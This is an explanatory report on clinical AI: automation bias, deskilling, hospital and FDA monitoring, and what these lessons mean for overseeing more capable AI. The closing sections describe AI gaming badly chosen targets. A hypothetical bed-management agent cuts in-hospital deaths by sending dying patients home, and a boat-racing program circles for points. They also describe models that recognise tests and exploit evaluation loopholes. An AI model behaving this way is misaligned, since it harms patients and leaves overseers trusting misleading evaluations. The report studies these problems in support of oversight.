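Doctors trained to use AI still miss some of its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

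Automation bias doesn't account for all of that gap. The comparison group got correct AI advice, so the doctors whose advice contained planted errors also missed out on correct help. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded 46 dermatology doctors' answers to multiple-choice questions before showing them answers from the model Llama 4 Scout. The model's answers cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After seeing them, the doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

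The citations made a large difference to which advice the doctors accepted.

| | Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched | Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor held firm |
|---|---|---|
| A citation seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors judged whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have found the source convincing because they already doubted their own answer. The lower right-hand figures also come from few decisions. Even so, the result is awkward for regulators who rely on clinicians to check the basis of a recommendation, because a plausible source can make a wrong answer harder to reject. Visual explanations do not reliably solve this problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy,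 and showing them an explanation did not eliminate the effect.

AI advice can cause more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed 29 wrong judgements to right ones and 38 right judgements to wrong ones. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it was associated with estimates further from the truth when they occurred.

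### Why accurate AI did not help radiologists

Clinicians can also respond to AI without becoming more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from a model published in 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the model's and the radiologists' judgements would have reached 0.88.

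Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18%, but the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. They became more accurate when the model's predicted probability of disease was very low, and less accurate when it was in the middle range. Giving them the patient's medical history, which the model lacked, did improve their accuracy.

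Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a hazy patch that multiplies those odds by six, to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. The AI detects the same patch and also gives 40%. If it has detected nothing else, the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who counts the patch again multiplies the odds by six a second time and reaches 80%. One who distrusts the AI and multiplies by only 2.5 reaches 62.5%, so a radiologist can underrate the AI and still be misled by it.

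The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five specialists because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to generative AI, which can give reasons as well as a probability.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on a tool. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of it in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, who examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres in 2021 and 2022. Zhou (2025) gives the details in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. After the centres introduced AI, they performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence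 interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The rise in the share of men, from 38% to 45%, cannot explain the fall in detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas. Zhou's other objections are harder to dismiss. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

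Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, also below the original 28.4%. Chance could explain that gap. But if something else, such as healthier patients, lowered detection both with and without AI, it would account for part of the apparent loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

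A change in attention is more plausible than doctors with an average of 28 years' experience forgetting within three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when a detection device was running. If that habit persists when the device is off, doctors will miss growths at the edge of the picture. However, they may find it easier to correct a habit than to recover a lost skill.

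Later evidence on deskilling is inconclusive. At one Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, doctors' detection showed no sign of decline over three years, but that study was also observational. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on changes over time as scarce. Trainees may be at greater risk than the Polish doctors, because they may never acquire the unaided skill if they have always worked with AI.

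If deskilling is real, trials in which the same doctors use AI on some patients but not others overstate the device's benefit, because the doctors' unaided performance declines. The US veterans' study largely avoids this problem because its comparison facilities never received the device, which may be another reason it found a smaller gain than COLO-DETECT.

### Which designs help?

Hospitals can time alerts better, as Penda did by giving advice before the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, or send fewer of them. But sending fewer has a drawback. In the NHS readers' experiment, cancers the software missed did more damage than false marks, which is a reason to make the software more sensitive. Greater sensitivity would usually produce more marks, though, and readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over those with none.

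Another option is for clinicians to record their own view before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends this, along with training on the AI's typical errors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order matters in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

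An independent first reading therefore did not produce better answers in that trial. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. Answering first does still leave a record of disagreements, which a hospital can use to find out who tends to be right. The AI's opinion also has to be independent. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the model's supposedly separate analysis drew on the doctor's answer, which was in the text the model received.

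Dividing cases between the model and radiologists avoids having to combine their opinions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that their chest X-ray model should decide the cases in which it is confident, and that radiologists should read most of the rest without seeing its prediction. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to read only about half the cases. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the best division would reduce harmful errors and save about $5 of a radiologist's time per patient. MASAI used a milder division, with at least one human reader for every mammogram.

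### Can human review make the result worse?

Whether review helps depends on how often the AI is right and how well the reviewer tells its right answers from its wrong ones. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes, then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

A hypothetical reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, review raises accuracy to 86%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to just under 93%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change.

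The lung pathology trial fits this pattern. The software's predictions were about 98% accurate, while the pathologists who saw them were 91% accurate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the preprint gives both), slightly higher than the doctors who used it, but the difference was not statistically significant. As models improve, routine review will probably lower average accuracy on more tasks.

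Average accuracy, however, counts every error equally, even though some harm patients far more than others. A reviewer who gets five harmless details wrong but stops one fatal prescription has done more good than harm. Clinicians also have information that the software lacks, such as the medical history that helped in the X-ray experiment. Tests on written cases leave out much of this advantage, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. Rare conditions barely affect a model's average score, so a high score is weak evidence that it can handle them. Wu and colleagues found that even the safest single model they tested gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, though doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37%.

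The other defence of human review is that patients need someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. This is a good reason to keep a doctor responsible, but being responsible doesn't give the doctor the time or ability to spot an error. Wu and colleagues argue that people cannot keep reviewing every case as the volume of AI advice grows, and they expect clinicians to move towards auditing the systems. They also found that a strong model can catch some of another model's errors, especially if the two come from different companies.

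Sending doctors only the cases that the software marks as uncertain would focus their effort where it helps most, but this depends on the software marking the cases it gets wrong as uncertain. It did not always do so at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists found eight cancers among the mammograms that the software had rated low-risk.

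## Who checks a system after it is installed?

In the United States, hospitals are mostly responsible for checking installed systems, and many do only part of this work. In 2024, 58% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported monitoring most or all of their models after installation. The FDA learns of some faults through recalls and incident reports, but these rarely reveal missed diagnoses. The FDA's programme for measuring how AI devices perform in use has only just begun. Clinicians who review cases one at a time can't see a fall in accuracy, which becomes visible only when someone counts results across many patients.

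### How a hospital can check a system

Checking starts before installation, when the hospital decides who will receive the output and what they should do with it. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after abdominal surgery, recommends defining a tool's intended use first. A tool for preparing patients for an operation needs different inputs, timing and thresholds from one for monitoring them afterwards.

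The hospital then runs the model silently on current patients, without showing its alerts to staff. The review recommends this phase for testing whether the data arrive in time, whether the software is reliable, how many alerts the model would raise and how accurate it is on live data. Stored records can hide timing problems. If a laboratory takes an hour to report a lactate result but the record shows when the blood was drawn, then in a test on stored records the model appears to use the result an hour before it was available. A silent run exposes this error and also gives the hospital its cleanest measure of accuracy, because no alert has yet affected a patient's treatment.

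Clinicians can use the silent results to choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts. At a hospital that admits 100 patients a day, the hypothetical alert in the first section would fire about 12 times a day and catch 60% of the ill patients. At the lower threshold from the previous section, it would catch 80% but fire about 32 times a day. If the rapid response team can see only 15 extra patients a day, the hospital needs the higher threshold.

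Overall results can hide a model's poor performance in some groups of patients. *From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions*, a guide to infections in intensive care, recommends routine audits that also report results for important subgroups, such as people on dialysis or with weakened immune systems. The choice of measure also matters, as it did for the care-management score that predicted costs.

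Once staff can see the alerts, the quickest way to detect a problem is to count alerts and missing inputs. For example, if the laboratory renames its lactate test and a sepsis model stops receiving the results, a hospital's weekly alerts may drop from 80 to 35. Staff can notice the drop within days, long before they know how many of the patients had sepsis.

Measuring accuracy takes longer. Reviewing the charts of flagged patients gives the PPV, but the missed cases are among the patients without an alert. In the first section's example, 12 of 885 such patients had the condition, so a reviewer reading 100 of their charts at random would expect to find one or two cases. Hospitals therefore usually need a definition that a computer can apply to every record, such as Sepsis-3, with clinicians checking a sample.

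Hospitals should also track what staff do after an alert and what happens to patients, including missed infections. These results are easy to misread because background trends can look like an effect of the model and successful alerts can lower its measured accuracy.

Someone must also be able to turn the system off. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, urges health systems to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). Different people may need to be responsible for overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit and bringing it back into use. A hospital might also set limits in advance, such as suspending an alert at once if a key input has been missing for a day, and holding a review if fewer than one in ten alerts are correct over three months. Without such limits,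 the people who championed the purchase can keep finding reasons to delay.

A hospital may also have good reason to remove an accurate alert that staff ignore, because it takes up their attention without changing what they do. If the hospital isn't sure whether an alert still helps, it can switch the alert off ward by ward in random order, which is a stepped-wedge trial in reverse.

### The staff and data this takes

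To check a system after it is installed, a hospital needs to store every score with the time, the inputs and the software version, and link it to what staff did and what happened to the patient. An analyst has to build and interpret that record, and clinicians need time to read charts.

Even a hospital that can pay for all this may have too few patients. Suppose it wants to confirm that a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of about 60%, to within ten percentage points either way. The usual formula for the number of sepsis cases is:

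n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = about 92

Here, p is the expected sensitivity, d is the tolerated error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs the records of about 3,100 patients. A rural hospital that admits 1,000 patients a year would need three years to collect them. Measuring sensitivity with the same precision in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients would take 30 years.

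Detecting a decline is even harder. To have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 385 sepsis cases from before the drop and 385 from after, or nearly 13,000 patients in each period. Twenty hospitals with 10,000 admissions a year each would together admit that many patients in less than a month. But combined figures can hide a fault at one hospital, such as a missing laboratory feed, so each hospital still has to monitor its own alerts and inputs.

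### How many hospitals do it?

The best-known figures come from a national survey analysed by Nong and colleagues (2025). According to Healthcare Dive's report on the survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias.

ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health technology, has since published results from the survey's 2024 round. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The table covers only those hospitals.

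| Local checks reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch, at least some models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after launch, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

Nong and colleagues' figures closely match the 2023 rows for "most or all models", so their 44% probably leaves out hospitals that had checked only some of their models for bias. Many of the other 56% had done so. Checking became more thorough between 2023 and 2024.

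These answers may still overstate how many hospitals check their systems. About half of the invited hospitals took part, and the head of information technology typically answered for them. A "yes" could mean anything from a one-off accuracy test to continuous monitoring with chart reviews. Most of the hospitals that didn't report a check answered "don't know" rather than "no". "Don't know" made up 15% of all answers about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. The figures also include non-clinical models, since 61% of the hospitals used predictive AI for billing and 67% for scheduling.

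The 2024 survey's questions on local checks covered only predictive AI, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, so the survey provides no data on how hospitals check scribes or chatbots. In the same survey, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI within their health records, and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year (Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*).

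Hospitals with fewer resources check their AI systems less. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had higher margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. Small, remote and independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a system. Nong and colleagues suggest that reasons for skipping checks include cost, a lack of technical skill and no financial reward (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

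Hospitals have less trouble assigning formal responsibility for these checks. Only 3% told ASTP/ONC that no listed person or committee was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Three-quarters named more than one, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each may also assume that another is checking.

### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Regulators see problems mainly when a company recalls a product, and recalling software often means correcting it. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

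About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that some faults were there from the start and that more testing before sale might have found them. But the figure probably overstates how early devices fail, because many of the devices were new. If a device authorised in early 2024 was recalled by November, the recall had to fall within its first year.

The study's lead author, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Most AI devices haven't, so that alone doesn't show that trials prevent recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too quickly. These companies may also have more recalls because they have more customers to notice faults and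 larger departments to handle recalls. The study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it missed any faults they fixed that way.

Recalls can deal with an error that affects everyone, such as a program that measures every tumour as too small. Incident reports are much worse at revealing missed diagnoses, as the audit of 691 devices suggested. An alert with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40 of every 100 sepsis cases when it is working normally. If its sensitivity falls to 45%, it misses 55, but doctors can't tell which 15 are additional because each looks like an expected miss. To detect the change, someone has to know the total number of patients who had sepsis, which incident reports don't include.

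In August 2026, ECRI extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors and called for more data (ECRI, 2026). This should uncover more faults that staff can recognise, such as an AI scribe that invents a medicine, but it won't measure how often a system misses disease.

### The rules in December 2026

A company can arrange in advance to change its model after sale. It writes a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company needs no new application for the changes it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

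For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test records. Extending the alert from adults to children would normally need a new submission. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that most makers of AI devices did not use such plans between 2023 and 2025. The plans let companies update a model faster when its performance declines, but a hospital may end up running a different model from the one it tested. The hospital needs notice of each new version and time to repeat the silent run.

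The FDA has no general system for measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures hospitals and companies use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

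Most of what followed is preparation:

- In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not binding. Ideas for monitoring include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).
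- In October the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months to finalise guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The guidance has been a draft since January 2025.
- On 3 December ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

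The ECRI project could provide the combined patient numbers that single hospitals lack. But if hospitals volunteer, those with good data teams are the most likely to join, so its results may look better than those at hospitals that never check their systems.

In 2024 a separate rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required developers of certified health-record systems to give users information for evaluating AI tools. The rule matters because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their records vendor, and some of those tools need no FDA clearance. President Trump's decision to rescind his predecessor's executive order on AI didn't repeal the rule, though the Association of Health Care Journalists links the rule's prospects to that decision. HTI-5, a deregulatory proposal that HHS published in December 2025, is a more direct threat because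 it would remove the requirement. Hospitals would be better off writing the same disclosures into their contracts than relying on the rule.

The European Union's AI Act divides the work more explicitly between providers and users. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance after sale. An organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it appears to pose a risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) gives the earlier expected date of 2026. Until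 the high-risk rules take effect, the EU's medical device law still requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

### Who should pay and answer for it?

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. It received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*).

*Developers* know when they change a model, earn money from every customer and could combine results from all of them. But they have a commercial reason to present those results favourably, and they can't count missed diagnoses unless hospitals send them patients' outcomes. If a product is built on another company's language model, that company may also update the model when the product's developer has changed nothing. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such updates.

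Hospitals control the threshold, the staffing and the response to an alert, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that evaluation is meaningful only in the setting where staff will use the system. These are good reasons to involve every hospital in the checks, but they don't justify making each one pay for all of them. Hundreds of hospitals would then repeat much of the same work, and the smallest would still have too few patients to detect a decline in the system's performance.

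Shared testing laboratories would spread the cost of checking systems. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run benchmark tests, maintain test data and judge a system's output. A laboratory could compare products fairly and retest each new version, but testing on stored cases wouldn't detect that one hospital's lactate results had stopped arriving. The laboratory would also need protection from the influence of companies whose fees might fund it.

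*The state* can compel companies and hospitals to share data, and it can pay for work that benefits everyone. But a regulatory specialist in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) thinks some of the FDA's ideas for monitoring after sale may need new legal powers. Businesses worry about the burden, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that oversight that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

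A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can see and control. Developers would pay for monitoring across all their customers and report results for each version and site. An independent body would check those reports, with public funding so that small hospitals are included. Hospitals would be responsible for their own data feeds, thresholds and responses to alerts.

Monitoring also needs someone with the power to act on its findings. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model four years after the Michigan test. This matters for the most contentious idea in the FDA's paper, accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. Its caution is reasonable while the monitoring system is still recruiting hospitals.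 If the FDA authorises a device on weaker evidence, it should first establish who will measure the results, who will pay and what results would justify taking the device off the market.

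## What does this record teach about specifying and overseeing more capable AI?

Hospitals used several clinical AI systems for years before independent researchers measured how well they worked, and poor results did not always end their use. That is a good reason to test more capable AI independently and to agree beforehand which results would stop its use. The clinical record is less helpful for deciding how to run those tests. A sepsis alert does one job, and researchers can count the patients it misses, while general-purpose models write software, give medical advice and carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. In March 2025 the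 figure was about one hour.

Some researchers expect institutions to correct the faults of more capable AI systems as they spread gradually. Others want regulators to approve powerful models in stages, as they do drugs and high-risk medical devices. Still others doubt that either approach would work for a system that behaves differently in tests than in use, or for one that causes irreversible harm.

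### Can institutions learn as they go?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that organisations can learn gradually as they adopt AI. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built with them and from the slow reorganisation of jobs around those products. Electric power took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations will try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they should find many faults while these are still easy to fix. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before giving it anything important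 to do.

They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect other AI to help developers detect it. Because nobody can foresee every risk, they favour *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage whatever goes wrong. Examples include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems.

Clinical AI includes good examples of such learning. Penda adjusted when its assistant gave advice, Google's team changed how Thai clinics handled rejected photographs, and Epic made its sepsis model rely much less on doctors' orders. The learning took effort, however. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* describes how Sepsis Watch disrupted working relationships at Duke that people had to repair before the tool could work as intended.

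In other cases, the learning was slow.

| System | In use by | Fault published | Found by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided detection for mammograms | 1998 | 2007 | Independent researchers | In 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms |
| Care-management risk score | 2013 | 2019 | Independent researchers | The manufacturer confirmed the bias and tested a new label |
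| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | 2018 | 2021 | University of Michigan researchers | Epic released version 2 in 2022, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in 2025 |

These cases are probably worse than average, because a fault that a hospital fixes within a week rarely gets into a journal. Still, the delays ranged from three to nine years, and in all three cases researchers outside the company published the fault. The mammogram software and the sepsis model stayed in use after publication.

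Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Epic Sepsis Model to explain why fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI slowly. The model did well in Epic's own tests and far worse in hospitals, which they attribute to errors that are hard to catch in complex models. The case fits their argument less well than they suggest, because version 1 was a simple weighted sum and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before the Michigan paper appeared. The software also received the doctor's antibiotic order, an input they say would be unavailable in real use, but by then the doctor already suspected sepsis.

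A company whose software is already in hundreds of hospitals can spread a new tool quickly without first proving it on less important tasks, and so can a company that replaces the model behind a popular chatbot. The sepsis model could only raise an alert, and a doctor still decided on the treatment. This limited the damage, but an AI agent that acts on its own lacks that protection.

In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They still think governments need a strong justification for restricting what companies release, but they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

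### When a system meets the wrong target

Deploying a system gradually can't correct an error that nobody measures. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the care-management score only by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses, which the developers had not used as the target. Testers of more capable AI can likewise check it against at least one measure of success that played no part in training.

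Narayanan and Kapoor describe a boat-racing program that never finished the race because it had learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points. They expect agents that pursue a single badly chosen score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The care-management score is a reason to doubt this, because it predicted costs well and health systems kept using it while it passed over sicker patients. Buyers may keep a product for years if it does well on the measure they track.

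Unlike a risk score, an agent can also change the figure itself. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to manage its beds so that fewer patients die in hospital. The agent could move deteriorating patients to intensive care sooner, or it could send dying patients home. Either would reduce deaths in hospital, and the hospital would notice the difference only if it also counted deaths after discharge.

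Human review is an unreliable way to catch such problems. In the clinical experiments, people often accepted wrong advice and ignored good advice. This suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control of AI without approving every decision, are right to look for other methods. Review also gets harder as tasks get longer. A radiologist can check the marks on a mammogram in half a minute, but someone checking several days' worth of programming must either spend hours on it or look only at samples. Researchers found most of the faults in clinical AI by counting results over many cases, and this may work better than human review for agents too.

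### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how regulators could borrow from the FDA to oversee foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The institute interviewed 20 experts and uses the FDA's treatment of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk group, as its example. A device's maker agrees on a test protocol with the FDA and must show at each stage that the device is safe and effective. The FDA can demand the underlying data, inspect the company and fine it for breaking the rules.

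Under the institute's proposals, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and document the model's abilities and risks. Outside auditors would examine the model, and the developer could not sell it without approval. High-risk uses would need a second approval. After launch, companies would have to report incidents and near misses, and restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

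The strongest argument for this system is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the product is safe before anyone uses it. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that without such a rule, the public or an enforcement agency has to show that the product caused harm, often long afterwards.

Clinical AI supports this argument mainly by showing what happens without strict premarket review. Hardly any AI devices have gone through premarket approval, the usual route for Class III devices, so the clinical record does not test the system the institute wants to copy. It does show that a regulator with strong powers may require little evidence of benefit. A law on general-purpose AI could create the same weakness if it let developers justify a new model by its similarity to an approved one.

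*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains where the comparison with drug regulation fails. It defines *approval regulation* as mandatory testing combined with the power to refuse the next step, such as sale. The two reinforce each other, because a drug company that needs approval for this product and later ones has good reason to test carefully. But the system relies on conditions that *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, meets only partly. The table adds clinical AI for comparison.

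| Condition | New drugs | Clinical AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Yes, a fixed molecule | Companies update it and hospitals tune it | Customers can train it further or connect it to new tools |
| Testers know which harms to look for | Mostly, such as liver damage | Mostly, such as missed cases and false alarms | Nobody has a full list |
| The regulator can see the tests | Mostly | Only for products that need clearance | Largely up to the developer |
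| The product does little harm before sale | Mostly | Mostly | No, because someone could steal or misuse it |

Clinical AI is already harder to regulate than drugs. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that a company can update a sepsis algorithm every week and that a generative model can change daily.

The most serious problem that Carpenter and Ezell raise is unknown harms. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not assume a severe enough fall in house prices. *Red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, has a similar limit because people mostly look for what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. For example, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres could help a regulator detect it.

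The AI Now Institute (2024) suggests that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than general-purpose models. The Kenyan trial, for example, could count treatment failures among patients whose clinicians used GPT-4o through AI Consult, but it could not have shown that GPT-4o was safe in general. Reviewing only the applications would miss other risks, though, because a model may also be able to help with a cyberattack, which no medical trial would test.

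How well approval works also depends on what companies do afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). A regulator that accepts weaker evidence in return for later studies should therefore expect that companies will never do some of them.

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug-style reporting of adverse events for AI already in use. Such reporting would work best for conspicuous failures, such as an agent that deletes a company's records. Like missed cases of sepsis, a small increase in bad advice spread over millions of users would be hard to detect this way.

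### What if a system can recognise a test?

Medicine may be a poor guide to overseeing more capable AI, because people can learn only from mistakes they can see and survive. A hospital can switch off a bad alert before the next patient arrives, but nobody can recall a stolen model or undo the deaths from a biological weapon made using AI. A general-purpose model also works in so many fields that a good record in one is weak evidence about the others.

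More capable AI may also behave misleadingly under test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to serious harm.

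*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that greater openness solves only some of these problems. A court could order a company to reveal the formula of a program that predicts reoffending, and any statistician could then check it. But according to Rost, even full access to a frontier model's internal workings and training records does not show how it would behave when it isn't being tested. Rost compared only six systems of oversight, was the only rater, and acknowledges that weak institutions might explain the pattern just as well as capable AI. Rost is also generous to medicine, rating the FDA's accountability for AI devices as strong partly because of its public summaries, most of which don't describe the people in the tests.

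The clinical record shows that tests can mislead even when the system cannot recognise them. The measured accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, depended heavily on which scores the researchers counted. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models, whose measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Independent teams can find this kind of error by testing in several ways. But if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, independent teams could all get the same wrong answer.

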